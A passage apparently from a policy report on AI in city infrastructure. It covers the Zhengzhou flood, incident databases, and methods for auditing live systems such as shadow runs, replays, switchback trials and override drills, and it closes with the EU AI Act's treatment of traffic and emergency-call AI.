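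If the software did go silent, a loss of power or communications would be a likely cause. *郑州"7·20"特大暴雨前后自动气象观测站运行分析*, a study of the area's automatic weather stations, found that more regional stations dropped out as the rain intensified, mainly because they lost power or communications. Stations in Gongyi and Dengfeng, two of the hilly areas with many deaths, could not send data on time because the storm had damaged nearby transmission masts. The regional stations later filled in 91.1% of their missing reports, which helps researchers but came too late for a warning. Global Times' *Highly digitalized Chinese cities withstand test of rains, floods* (2021) reports that 775,000 households in Zhengzhou lost power, but Caixin dates many of the power cuts to late on 20 July, after the tunnel had filled.

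The other explanation is that the systems sent alerts and officials ignored them. The same officials did not order closures after five red alerts from the weather bureau, so they might well have ignored alerts from a new monitoring system too. Their behaviour does not prove that the systems sent any alerts, though. Both explanations could be partly right if useful alerts went out in the morning and the sensors failed in the afternoon.

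A log of each alert, its recipient and the time someone opened it would settle the matter. The city told the South China Morning Post that it would investigate why its smart systems had failed to protect people. The State Council investigators mention neither system in their published interview. They list weak "technological support" among the city's shortcomings but do not say which technology.

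### Closing the tunnel in time

The evidence about the tunnel's managers is much clearer. *Managing Extreme Rainfall and Flooding Events* reports that they did not follow their own flood plan and closed the tunnel more than an hour late. The water submerged 247 cars. Six people drowned, including two schoolchildren who had ridden in on an electric bicycle, according to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*.

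Automatic closure already existed elsewhere in China. Hou (2021), in *Measures needed to minimize risk*, describes a system in 19 tunnels in Guangzhou's Huangpu district. It sets off flashing lights and a broadcast warning when the water is 10 cm deep, and lowers the barriers at 27 cm. The water at one of the Zhengzhou tunnel's exit ramps was over 40 cm deep at 15:00. A system with Guangzhou's threshold and a sensor there would have lowered the barriers at least 76 minutes before the tunnel actually closed.

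The estimate is rough, because Wang Jia and colleagues drew part of their timeline from news reports and other online material. An engineer also told Hou that it was very hard to know whether such a system would work in a flood as large as Zhengzhou's. But barriers can save lives without holding back the water if they keep new drivers out while traffic inside can still leave. In Zhengzhou, cars were backing up in the tunnel by 15:38.

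Wang Jia and colleagues also modelled how much a faster response would have helped. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead directly to it. The probability of a whole chain of events is the product

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P\big(X_i \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X_i)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$ stands for the direct causes of event $X_i$. When the emergency plan, traffic control and rescue were all late, the probability of both casualties and serious vehicle losses was 0.494. When all three were on time, it fell to 0.152. Carrying out the emergency plan promptly made the largest difference of the three.

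These probabilities are expert judgements rather than measurements. The experts put the chance of casualties in a badly flooded tunnel at 55% even when the plan and the rescue are both on time. That seems too high, since hardly anyone would be inside if the plan had closed the tunnel early. The network also leaves out alerts, so it can't show whether a working "smart tunnel" system would have changed the result.

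### What Zhengzhou changed

When heavy rain returned a month later, the city closed workplaces, schools and public transport (Dialogue Earth, *Improving China's extreme weather response*). It did so again in August 2025. *Zhengzhou issues flood alert, orders closures amid heavy rainfall* (Shi and Liu, 2025) reports a red alert at 13:20 and a citywide suspension the same day. The emergency response had only reached Level III, according to *China's Zhengzhou Issues Red Rainstorm Warning, Hikes Emergency Flood Response Status* (Ma and Zhang, 2025), so the city no longer waited for the top level before closing. The tunnel flooded again, but this time it was closed. The 2025 storm was much weaker, so it did not fully test the new approach. The highest reading by mid-afternoon was 122 mm, compared with 624 mm in a day in 2021.

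The guidance attached to red alerts has also become more specific. Huanqiu's *暴雨红色预警!河南连下5天* (2025) reports that alerts for other Henan cities came with instructions to promptly close sunken tunnels and underground car parks.

Zhengzhou has also bought sensors and cameras for 415 important points, including 12 tunnels and 152 places where roads tend to flood, according to Zhengzhou Evening News's *智慧防汛* (2025). Barriers at tunnel entrances can now drop automatically or by remote control when the water reaches a set level. A separate river-flood system, which runs on the city brain's network and computers, simulates how water will spread and sends warnings to staff phones.

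The barriers are a good use of autonomous mode because a late closure can drown drivers, while a false one sends them on a detour. Waiting for an official's approval therefore adds more danger than it removes. Staff should still be able to close a tunnel before the water reaches the threshold, and should have to inspect it before reopening it. The newspaper does not mention whether the barriers work without the central platform or mains power. A local sensor and a battery would let them close even if the same storm cut off both.

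### Three databases of AI incidents

Anyone looking for similar failures elsewhere can search three public databases, which collect their entries in different ways.

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles. Editors check whether each report describes a harm or near miss in which an AI system allegedly played a part, then group all reports about the same event under a single number.

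AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), which the British communications consultant Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, has a wider scope. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so it can include a disputed system even when nobody has identified a particular harmful event.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on automation. Its monitor collects news articles, and software sorts them into incidents (AI has led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and background information. The monitor covers far more news than volunteers could read, but more mistakes get through.

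The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor all include some city systems. The first has a case in which a jaywalking camera misidentified someone, the second covers the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, and the third includes Seattle's emergency-call prompts, though its link to a lawsuit is probably wrong.

Another OECD entry shows why a simple count would be misleading. *AI-Powered Traffic Lights Slash Congestion and Accidents in Chengdu* concerns a 3.1 km road in south-western China where police introduced AI signal control. Queues became about 200 metres shorter and accidents fell by 33.8%, according to the news reports. The monitor nevertheless lists the project as an "AI incident". According to its AI-generated explanation, the effect on harm was "positive", but a reduction in injuries must count because injuries fall within the definition.

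The software applied this reasoning inconsistently. It classified two of the three articles about the project as incidents, but classified the third as background information because it described no harm. A researcher who counted entries about traffic lights would record a reported safety improvement as a failure. Before using the monitor for statistics, researchers should read a random sample of its entries to estimate its precision, as they would for any other alert system.

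### Wrongful traffic penalties

The jaywalking case happened in 2018 in Ningbo, a city in eastern China. A camera photographed a bus advertisement showing the face of Dong Mingzhu, a well-known businesswoman. The system identified her as a pedestrian crossing on red and displayed her picture on a public screen. The police admitted the mistake and deleted the record.

Human review does not always catch such errors. In the Netherlands, a camera flagged a driver, Tim Hansen, for holding a phone. An official had to check the image before a fine could be issued, but Hansen was still fined €380 in 2023. He said he had only been scratching his head. The reviewer had only the same ambiguous photograph as the software.

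A single fault can also affect thousands of people. In 2024, New York's transport authority acknowledged that its AI cameras on buses had led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets. A database that gives each event one entry would count all of these errors the same as the single error in Hansen's case.

Wrongful fines are among the easiest AI errors to discover because the person accused receives a letter and has a reason to object. Nobody receives a letter when a camera misses a crash or a badly timed light delays an ambulance, so enforcement errors will tend to make up a larger share of public records than of actual failures. Successful appeals still undercount wrongful fines, since some people pay to avoid the trouble of appealing. A city could get a better estimate by having independent reviewers check a random sample of tickets, including uncontested ones.

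### Why the records cannot give failure rates

The number of entries in a database depends on three things:

$$\text{entries}=U\times f\times r.$$

Here $U$ is the number of times cities used the system, $f$ is the share of uses that caused a harmful failure, and $r$ is the share of those failures that reached the database. The databases publish only the left-hand side.

Suppose two cities each make a million automated signal changes. The first has 100 harmful failures, two of which reach the press, and the second has ten, five of which do. An incident database built from press reports would have more entries for the second city, although its failure rate is a tenth of the first city's.

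Zhengzhou shows how low $r$ can be, even for deaths. More than a week after the flood, the city had reported only 97 fatalities to higher authorities. The investigators found that officials at various levels had concealed 139 of the dead and missing. Officials who hide deaths are unlikely to report that a sensor went offline or that nobody opened an alert. Outsiders also struggle to fill such gaps. *Managing Extreme Rainfall and Flooding Events* had to rely mainly on official sources because interviews with local officials were not possible, partly due to the sensitivity of the subject.

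Aviation has a much better system for recording incidents. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of every accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a flight-control failure, even if nobody is hurt. The authorities also estimate total flying hours, so they can publish accidents per 100,000 hours. NASA runs a separate, voluntary scheme in which pilots and controllers report mistakes confidentially. These reports are good for finding hazards, but NASA warns against using them to estimate how common a problem is.

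Cities could copy both parts. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents, but a city can start its own reporting without waiting for a law. It could require operators to report every unplanned switch to a fallback state, every failed override and every urgent alert that nobody opened in time. It could then publish these reports alongside the number of decisions the AI made. A confidential channel would help staff report near misses they might otherwise hide. The figures would still be less complete than aviation's, because a badly timed green light, unlike an aircraft accident, may leave no trace.

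### Attacks on city systems

Deliberate attacks are another source of failure. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

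City services were vulnerable to cyberattacks before these tools existed. In May 2023, a ransomware group called Royal attacked the city of Dallas, about a month after getting in with stolen login details. The attack disrupted the computer-aided dispatch system, so dispatchers had to write down calls by hand and direct crews by radio. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the attackers used AI, but cities could face this kind of disruption more often if AI makes such attacks cheaper.

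An attack can be harder to handle than an ordinary fault because the intruder may also reach the backup. A city should therefore keep its fallback timing plans and dispatch records where the main platform's accounts can't change them, and practise disconnecting the platform while the services keep running. It should also record attacks in the same log as other failures, because anyone searching for AI incidents will miss an attack on a traffic system that is recorded only in a cybersecurity file.

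## How auditors test a live system

Incident records leave out failures that nobody noticed, so an auditor who wants a failure rate has to test the system itself. The auditor has to do this while the system is running, because a city can't shut down its traffic signals or emergency dispatch for a test.

### Shadow mode before launch

In shadow mode, the AI runs on live data, but its output has no effect on the street. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to AI that learns by trial and error, places this step after simulator tests and before a limited launch. Full launch should wait until engineers have tested both the monitoring and the procedure for switching back to the old system.

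To check a crash detector, an auditor could hide its alerts from the traffic desk for two months, then compare them with the crashes recorded in police reports and emergency calls. Live data brings problems that a prepared test may leave out. *Towards Intelligent Traffic Signaling in Dhaka City Based on Vehicle Detection* (2025) compared a software-generated signal schedule with the traffic police's schedule at a working junction. Glare affected some cameras, and an ambulance and a passing VIP interrupted the schedule.

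*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a shadow run can add. In an experiment with updates to embodied agents (AI that acts through a robot or similar body), isolated tests found 60% of the faults detected before launch. Shadow runs found the other 40%, including unstable retries, which the isolated tests never caught.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow run in public services. A model listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless, while officials went on distributing rental assistance as before. Over the next 12 months, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and the existing process had missed 17 people whom the model would have recommended for help. The result supports the model's predictions, but it can't show whether rental assistance would have kept those people housed. The researchers planned a randomised trial to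 find out.

Shadow mode is less informative for traffic signals. If the AI proposes ten more seconds of green for the ring road, the extra cars never arrive at the next junction, because the old controller still runs the signals. An auditor can check whether each proposed plan is legal and sensible, but not whether it would improve traffic. Operators don't see the output either, so a shadow run doesn't show whether they would act on it. Operators may not use even accurate output, as in Copenhagen, where dispatchers made little use of software that was better than they were at finding cardiac arrests.

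The results of a shadow run also go out of date. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new versions of language models and that the organisations using them change the instructions and reference documents. A city should repeat at least a short shadow run before each major update.

### Replaying logged events

In a replay, the auditor feeds recorded inputs through a copy of the model and compares the result with the original log. A mismatch may mean that the log is incomplete, that the supplier provided the wrong version of the model or that someone altered the output. The auditor can then change one thing at a time, such as removing a camera or raising the threshold, to see how the system would have handled the same crash. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor has to run each case several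 times.

Dutch inspectors used a closely related method on OXREC, a tool that predicts whether suspects and offenders will reoffend. The probation service uses its predictions in advice to prosecutors and courts. The inspectors read the program code and its version history, according to the justice inspectorate's 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"). They found that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and given drug problems the wrong weight since the tool's launch in 2018.

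The inspectors then generated all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers and calculated each prediction twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did it. For general reoffending, about 21% of the combinations fell into the wrong risk category, 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. The simulation counted every combination once, regardless of how common it is among real people, so the share of actual cases with a wrong category could be higher or lower. Replaying the roughly 43,500 cases a year in which staff used the tool would show the actual share and identify the people affected.

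An exact rerun of the faulty software would have matched the log and so revealed no errors. The inspectors could identify the errors because scientists had published the correct formulas. For a supplier's secret model, an auditor needs another standard, such as confirmed crashes or cases that experts have labelled.

### Switching the AI on and off

An on-off trial lets the AI affect traffic, unlike shadow mode or replay. The auditor divides time into blocks, runs the AI in some and the stored timing plans in the others, and compares the results. Researchers call this a switchback experiment. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) explains that switching the whole system at once avoids distortions caused by its parts affecting each other. For example, if the AI controlled only every second junction, it might shorten the queues there by shifting them to the junctions in between.

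A bad schedule can produce a false result. If the AI always runs from 7 to 9 a.m. and the old plans from 9 to 11, the morning rush will make the AI look slow. The auditor can avoid this by pairing similar blocks, such as the same two hours on consecutive Tuesdays, and tossing a coin to decide which gets the AI. If the AI makes no difference, the chance that traffic is faster with it in all of eight pairs is

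$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8=\frac{1}{256}\approx 0.4\%.$$

With only four pairs, the chance is about 6%, too high to rule out luck.

Queues left over from one block can also distort the results of the next. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) examines how a trial's power to detect an effect depends on the length of the blocks and the amount of time researchers discard at the start of each. Discarding 20 minutes removes a sixth of a two-hour block but two-thirds of a half-hour one. A large city can collect more comparisons by randomizing each district separately, much as *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes for trials with several units. This works best if little traffic passes between the districts.

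A fair trial also compares the AI with up-to-date timing plans. In a simulation of one urban network, *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that a shorter fixed plan removed much of the apparent advantage of signals that respond to detectors. A city that hasn't updated its timing plans for ten years should update them before the trial. Otherwise it may credit the AI with a gain that a signal engineer could have achieved in a few weeks.

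Some cities have tested adaptive signals by turning them off. Engineers in Mesa, Arizona, replaced theirs with ordinary coordinated plans for about 30 days. According to *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, a guide from the US highway agency FHWA, average travel times from GPS-equipped cars showed no clear difference between the two. An average can hide improvements on side streets or on unusually busy days, and one long test period is weaker evidence than many randomly assigned ones. Still, the result is a good reason to ask for an on-off trial before paying for a more complex system. An independent assessment for FDOT, Florida's transport department, made a similar comparison on a corridor in Jacksonville.

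On-off trials with short blocks miss slow changes. For example, drivers will start to use a road once they learn it has become faster, which may cancel part of the gain over several months. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) simulates this process in downtown Denver over 60 days, with travel demand shifting in response to the signals. On-off trials are also unlikely to include a flood or a failed data centre, and deaths are too rare for a few weeks of data to show an effect on safety.

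### Sampling what the system did not flag

To find the crashes that a running system misses, someone has to look at records it did not flag. Suppose a share $p$ of these records contains a missed incident. The chance that a random sample of $n$ records contains none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

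If reviewers check 3,000 unflagged records and find no missed incidents, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of unflagged records that are missed incidents is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With 100,000 unflagged records a day, that allows up to 100 missed incidents daily. If the system correctly flags 50 incidents a day, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

To lower the bound to ten a day, the auditor would have to review 30,000 records without finding a missed incident. At 20 seconds each, that is about 167 hours of viewing, compared with 17 hours for the original sample. If reviewers notice only 80% of the incidents they see, the bound from 3,000 records rises to about 125 a day. The auditor can estimate the share they notice by mixing recordings of known incidents into the sample.

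Reviewers can find misses with less work by taking extra records with scores just below the threshold, as long as the auditor corrects for this when calculating the overall rate. They should still include some records with very low scores, because a crash filmed through a dirty lens may score close to zero. Checking confirmed crashes from emergency calls is even quicker, but it leaves out crashes that nobody reported.

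### Unannounced override drills

A drill tests whether the people on duty can stop the AI and whether the fallback works when they do. The auditor agrees on safety limits with the head of operations, such as holding no drill during a storm and placing an engineer at each junction who can end the drill immediately. The auditor then picks an hour at random, which may fall at night or on a weekend, and tells the operator to stop the AI at six named junctions.

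During the drill, the auditor records how long the operator takes to find the control, whom they have to ask for permission, and when the stored plan starts. Someone should watch the lights in the street, because the control-room screen may show a command that never reached the junction. The drill ends only when the AI is back in control and the log contains the whole episode.

Drills reveal expired passwords, missing timing plans, operators without the authority to act and contractors who don't answer the phone at night. An announced drill may miss all of these, since managers can put their best people on the shift and check the passwords beforehand. Even an unannounced drill can't show whether operators would notice a fault on their own, because the auditor has told them about it, so auditors use planted errors to test that.

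Ten successful drills are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a procedure that fails 26% of the time would still pass all ten about one time in 20.

Drills can also test the belief that an agency can't manage without its AI. The Dutch probation service told the inspectors that suspending OXREC would seriously disrupt its work. But DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the service had stopped using its risk tools by the time the findings made the news. If the service had practised working without them, it would have known much earlier how much disruption to expect.

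### What public audit offices have found

Public auditors often rely on documents and interviews instead of tests like these. An early case is the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The auditors chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed especially likely to cause problems. They answered a fixed set of questions about each algorithm's management, data, privacy and IT security, then scored the remaining risk.

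Three of the nine audited systems met the basic requirements, including one that matches number plates to addresses for traffic fines. One of the six that failed forecasts where and when incidents are likely, and the police had not checked it for bias. All three that passed were technically simple, and none of the nine both used complex technology and made decisions automatically, so the audit did not cover anything quite like AI signal control. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), also warns against applying the results to government as a whole, because the auditors deliberately chose risky cases.

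A pass meant that the agency had taken measures against the main risks. The auditors did not measure how often each algorithm was wrong. They did find that agencies processing large volumes of data often treated the absence of error messages as proof that everything worked, and did not always compare the algorithm's inputs with its outputs. In a city brain, this weakness could let missing footage go unnoticed. With 2,000 cameras, the system should analyse 48,000 hours of video a day. If it logs only 45,600, 5% of the footage never reached the detector, and a sample of the detector's output would not reveal this.

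In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the Dutch government was using or had tested 433 AI systems. Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Auditors need to know that a system exists before they can test it, but the Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that only 5% of the systems were in the public register.

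The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes tests of AI "scribes", which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into medical notes. The province's procurement agency had approved 20 suppliers of these systems. The agency gave each supplier the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the notes. Nine of the 20 systems made up information, 12 recorded the wrong drug, and 17 missed important details about mental health in at least one test.

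The agency approved these suppliers anyway. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score, against 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a supplier could pass with zero for accuracy. The suppliers also produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but nobody could tell whether they had run the recordings several times and sent in the best version. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they showed that most of these systems made serious mistakes.

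The City of Fort Worth Department of Internal Audit's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) covers work closer to that of a city brain. The Texas city uses AI to transcribe and translate 911 calls and to separate emergencies from other calls. The auditors surveyed 27 departments, interviewed staff and watched employees use AI. They found no breaches of city policy and concluded that users checked the AI's output for accuracy, though people tend to check more carefully when an auditor is watching. They reported no error rates, so a reader can't tell how often the software puts a real emergency in the wrong queue.

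The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* examined what residents received from the chatbot on a city services website, and found that it appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The report also concluded that the city had managed the project and its contracts poorly.

### What the log has to contain

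Most of these tests depend on records the city must start keeping long before the auditor arrives. The log for a crash alert must contain seven items.

| Item | What to record | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The video or measurements, and the state of each sensor | Whether bad data caused the error |
| Version | The model, its threshold and other settings, and any written instructions | Whether an update caused it |
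| Output | The score and the proposed action, even when there was no alert | Whether someone later changed the result |
| What the operator saw | The alert and the other information on the screen | Whether the operator had grounds to disagree |
| What the operator did | Accepted, changed, dismissed or never opened it | Whether a person or a timer made the decision |
| Response time | When the alert appeared, and when the operator opened it and acted | Whether there was enough time to intervene |
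| Outcome | What the patrol or ambulance crew found | Whether the decision was right |

All the systems involved need synchronized clocks. If the dispatch computer's clock runs two minutes behind the camera system's, an alert that came a minute before the first emergency call will appear to have come after it.

The order in which operators see a prediction and record their own judgement also matters. Dutch probation officers agreed with OXREC in 78% of cases, but the inspectors could not establish what the officers would have decided without it. The officers saw the prediction just before entering their final judgement. If the software had recorded their own view first, at least in a random sample of cases, the inspectors could have seen from the log how often the tool changed an officer's mind.

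### Privacy and retention limits

A complete log is also a detailed record of where people went and what they said. Replay works best with the original video, and sampling requires footage of people who did nothing unusual, but European privacy law requires agencies to collect no more personal data than they need. The Algemene Rekenkamer criticised the Dutch police for collecting data on nationality that their forecasting system never used in its calculations, although an auditor checking for bias might want that data.

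A city can reduce the conflict between auditing and privacy by keeping different records for different periods. Software could pick 3,000 of the day's 100,000 unflagged records at random before the rest are due for deletion, and the city would keep those 3,000 only until reviewers had finished. Scores, version numbers and response times take little space and reveal much less about individuals, so the city could keep them for years. To test for bias, the auditor could use volunteers or staged recordings instead of collecting sensitive data about everyone.

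Under this compromise, nobody can replay an incident that comes to light six months later unless it was in the sample or set off an alert, because the city will have deleted the rest of the video. An auditor could still use stored measurements, such as speeds and queue lengths, to check the signal plan, but not to check whether the camera software measured them correctly.

The city also has to protect the log. In the 2022 Dutch audit, six of the nine organisations did not know exactly which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. A city needs to decide in advance which parts of an audit log it would have to release. Fort Worth's AI policy, for example, treats everything that staff enter into AI systems as potentially subject to the state's public information law.

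### Supplier secrecy and the right to audit

The Dutch agency responsible for identity data had outsourced software that checks passport photographs. The contract had no clear terms about the algorithm, and the agency ended up unable to check the software for itself. Checking a system is even harder for outsiders. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of a system that Rotterdam used to score the risk of people seeking government services.

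The Netherlands Court of Audit recommends written agreements with suppliers and continuous checks that they keep to them. For a city brain, the contract should give the auditor the right to:

- copy the logs in a format that other software can read;
- run tests on the exact version in use, with data the supplier has not seen;
- use earlier versions, which the supplier must keep for an agreed period;
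- receive notice of updates before they go live;
- publish error rates and the results of drills without the supplier's approval.

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in protecting their code from competitors. Auditors can often respect that interest by running the tests on the supplier's premises and publishing the results without the code. Ontario's experience suggests that the auditor should bring the test data and watch the run. But some questions require access to the code. Dutch inspectors learned from the version history that the errors in OXREC were seven years old, which they could not have learned by testing the current software.

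Access is of limited use if the auditor depends on the people under review. Fort Worth's auditors work for the city, which probably made it easier to arrange interviews but gives residents less assurance than an outside review would. The accounting firm that evaluated Beijing's signals also coached the project's managers. The auditor should choose the samples and drill dates, and neither the supplier nor the operating department should control the audit's budget.

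Independent auditors may also lack the skills to test a live system. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (Heyaca and Pallotta, 2026) lists limited in-house technical expertise among the main obstacles to audit offices' own use of AI. An office that struggles to use AI will probably struggle to test it. It can hire specialists, but should ask whether they also work for the system's supplier or hope to.

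Even a good audit may change little unless someone later checks whether its recommendations were followed. New York State's comptroller found in 2026 that New York City had only partly carried out his office's 2023 recommendations on AI, according to City & State New York's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The Dutch inspectors asked the probation service to report on its progress every six months.

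## Laws and assurance frameworks for public-sector AI

Auditors need records and access for most of their tests. A city's location and what its AI does determine whether the city must keep those records, train the people who monitor the AI, or tell residents about it. Few of the rules mention city brains, and several of the best-known frameworks bind only national governments.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it bind a city? |
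|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Suppliers and users of AI, with most duties reserved for "high-risk" systems | Yes, mainly if the system is high-risk |
| EU data protection law | Anyone who processes personal data | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025), which replaced M-24-10 | Federal agencies | No |
| US surveillance ordinances, such as those of Seattle and Oakland | Departments of the city that passed the ordinance | Yes, for the technology it covers |
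| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Federal departments | No |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some of their agencies | No, though councils may use it |
| Australia's national assurance framework (2024) | Federal, state and territory governments, through their own policies | Not by itself |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Companies and state bodies | Yes |
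| Hangzhou's city brain regulation (2021) | The city's own departments | Yes |

China also has national technical standards for smart cities. Most carry the code GB/T, which marks them as recommended, so a city must follow one only if a law or contract requires it.

The newest guidance, a toolbox for "people-centred" smart cities that two UN agencies launched on 4 November 2026, is also voluntary. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), the toolbox recommends light safeguards for routine work such as drafting and transcription, and much stricter ones where AI affects legal rights, public safety or essential services.

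American cities have the most freedom to choose their own rules. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes accountability as centralised in the federal government but often informal and inconsistent in local government. Although this description draws on earlier research and the study's 30 cases are not a representative sample, it is consistent with the table. An American city without a surveillance ordinance may have no AI-specific duty to assess its traffic software.

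### Which EU dates apply

The AI Act is the most detailed of these laws, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

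| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most live facial recognition by police, and a duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the enforcement powers of national authorities |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include road traffic and emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

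A supplier that has sold one unit of a model before the high-risk rules start can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Under the 2024 text, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city could therefore buy signal software in 2028 and run it for two years without the high-risk safeguards. It is less clear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change and end this grace period early.

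The delay arose because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the harmonised standards that suppliers can follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. Enforcement may also start late in some countries because, according to Data Protection Report (2026), it can begin only once each state has set up its authority.

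Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the delay is equally a problem for anyone who wants stronger protection. A city signing a five-year contract now will still be using the system when the duties start, so it would benefit from writing those duties into the contract.

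### Emergency calls are clearly high-risk

Under the AI Act, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission published its interpretation in May 2026 in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final. In the part on general principles, the European Commission (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

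Annex III lists AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets dispatch priorities. The Copenhagen system almost exactly matches one of the draft's examples, software that monitors a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker. A tool like the one in New Orleans, which determines whether a caller is reporting a known crash, would probably also count because it classifies emergency calls.

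A system gets the same risk classification whether a person must approve its actions, can veto them, or lets it run autonomously. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, not as a way to avoid that status. This is sensible, because a dispatcher who relies on a wrong recommendation can harm a patient, just as software acting alone can.

The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, provided they don't profile people. One example in the draft is software that interprets wildfire or flood data so that commanders can decide where to place crews in advance. If the same kind of software clearly recommends how to allocate crews to contain a fire, it is high-risk. General flood forecasting with no link to dispatch is not on the list, so a flood-warning system like Zhengzhou's could fall outside the high-risk rules even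 though many people could die if the response to its warnings is late.

The draft also places transcription of emergency calls outside the high-risk category, even if the software picks out keywords. This exclusion is harder to defend, because a wrong street name can send an ambulance to the wrong place. The draft classifies a live translation tool for transport staff as high-risk because communication between drivers and the control centre affects safety. The same argument applies at least as strongly to communication between a panicked caller and an ambulance dispatcher.

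### Traffic signals and the "safety component" test

AI for road traffic is high-risk only if it is a "safety component" in managing or operating critical infrastructure. The European Commission adds that the operator must be a road authority or traffic-system operator that its country has designated as critical. Countries had until July 2026 to designate these operators, but they don't have to publish the names. Residents may therefore not be able to find out whether the high-risk rules cover their city's traffic lights.

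The omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. AI now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Parliament and Council explain that AI intended solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient has no safety purpose.

A signal optimiser sold only to shorten queues has no safety purpose, so its classification depends on what happens when it fails. At a junction with a working conflict monitor and a controller that enforces minimum times, a bad signal plan mainly causes delay. Under the Commission's draft, assessors should consider such backups, so better fallbacks weaken the case for classifying a city's AI as high-risk.

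That is reasonable where the danger is a collision, but less so where it is an ambulance stuck in a queue, which no conflict monitor can prevent. The draft seems to recognise this in one example, a control system that can give some road users priority. The system counts as high-risk partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock or obstruct emergency services.

The other examples support different conclusions. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but a "traffic flow optimisation system" that analyses live data without directly triggering changes is not. Having an engineer enter the software's plan by hand might therefore take the software outside the rules, although the Commission says elsewhere that human involvement does not affect classification. The draft came out two months before the new definition became law, and the final version may treat these examples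 differently.

Suppliers have some influence over whether the rules apply, because a product's intended purpose includes what they claim in their sales material. U4SSC's summary of the Tongzhou project reports fewer traffic conflicts as well as faster journeys. A supplier that advertised in Europe that its product reduced conflicts would find it hard to maintain that the product was solely for efficiency. A supplier of identical software that advertised only faster journeys would have a better chance of avoiding the rules.

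Until a court or the final guidelines settle the matter, a city should assume that AI with direct control of its signals is high-risk. A city that wrongly assumes otherwise may have to replace a system that cannot produce the logs or be stopped in the way the Act requires, while wrongly treating the system as high-risk only leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

### Most public-order alerts fall outside

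The AI Act's list of high-risk police uses mainly covers software that assesses individuals, for example by predicting whether someone will reoffend. The European Commission therefore leaves out detectors for gunshots, weapons, suspicious parcels, raised arms and fighting stances. It also leaves out maps that predict dangerous crowding, if they use only location, crowd density and other non-personal data.

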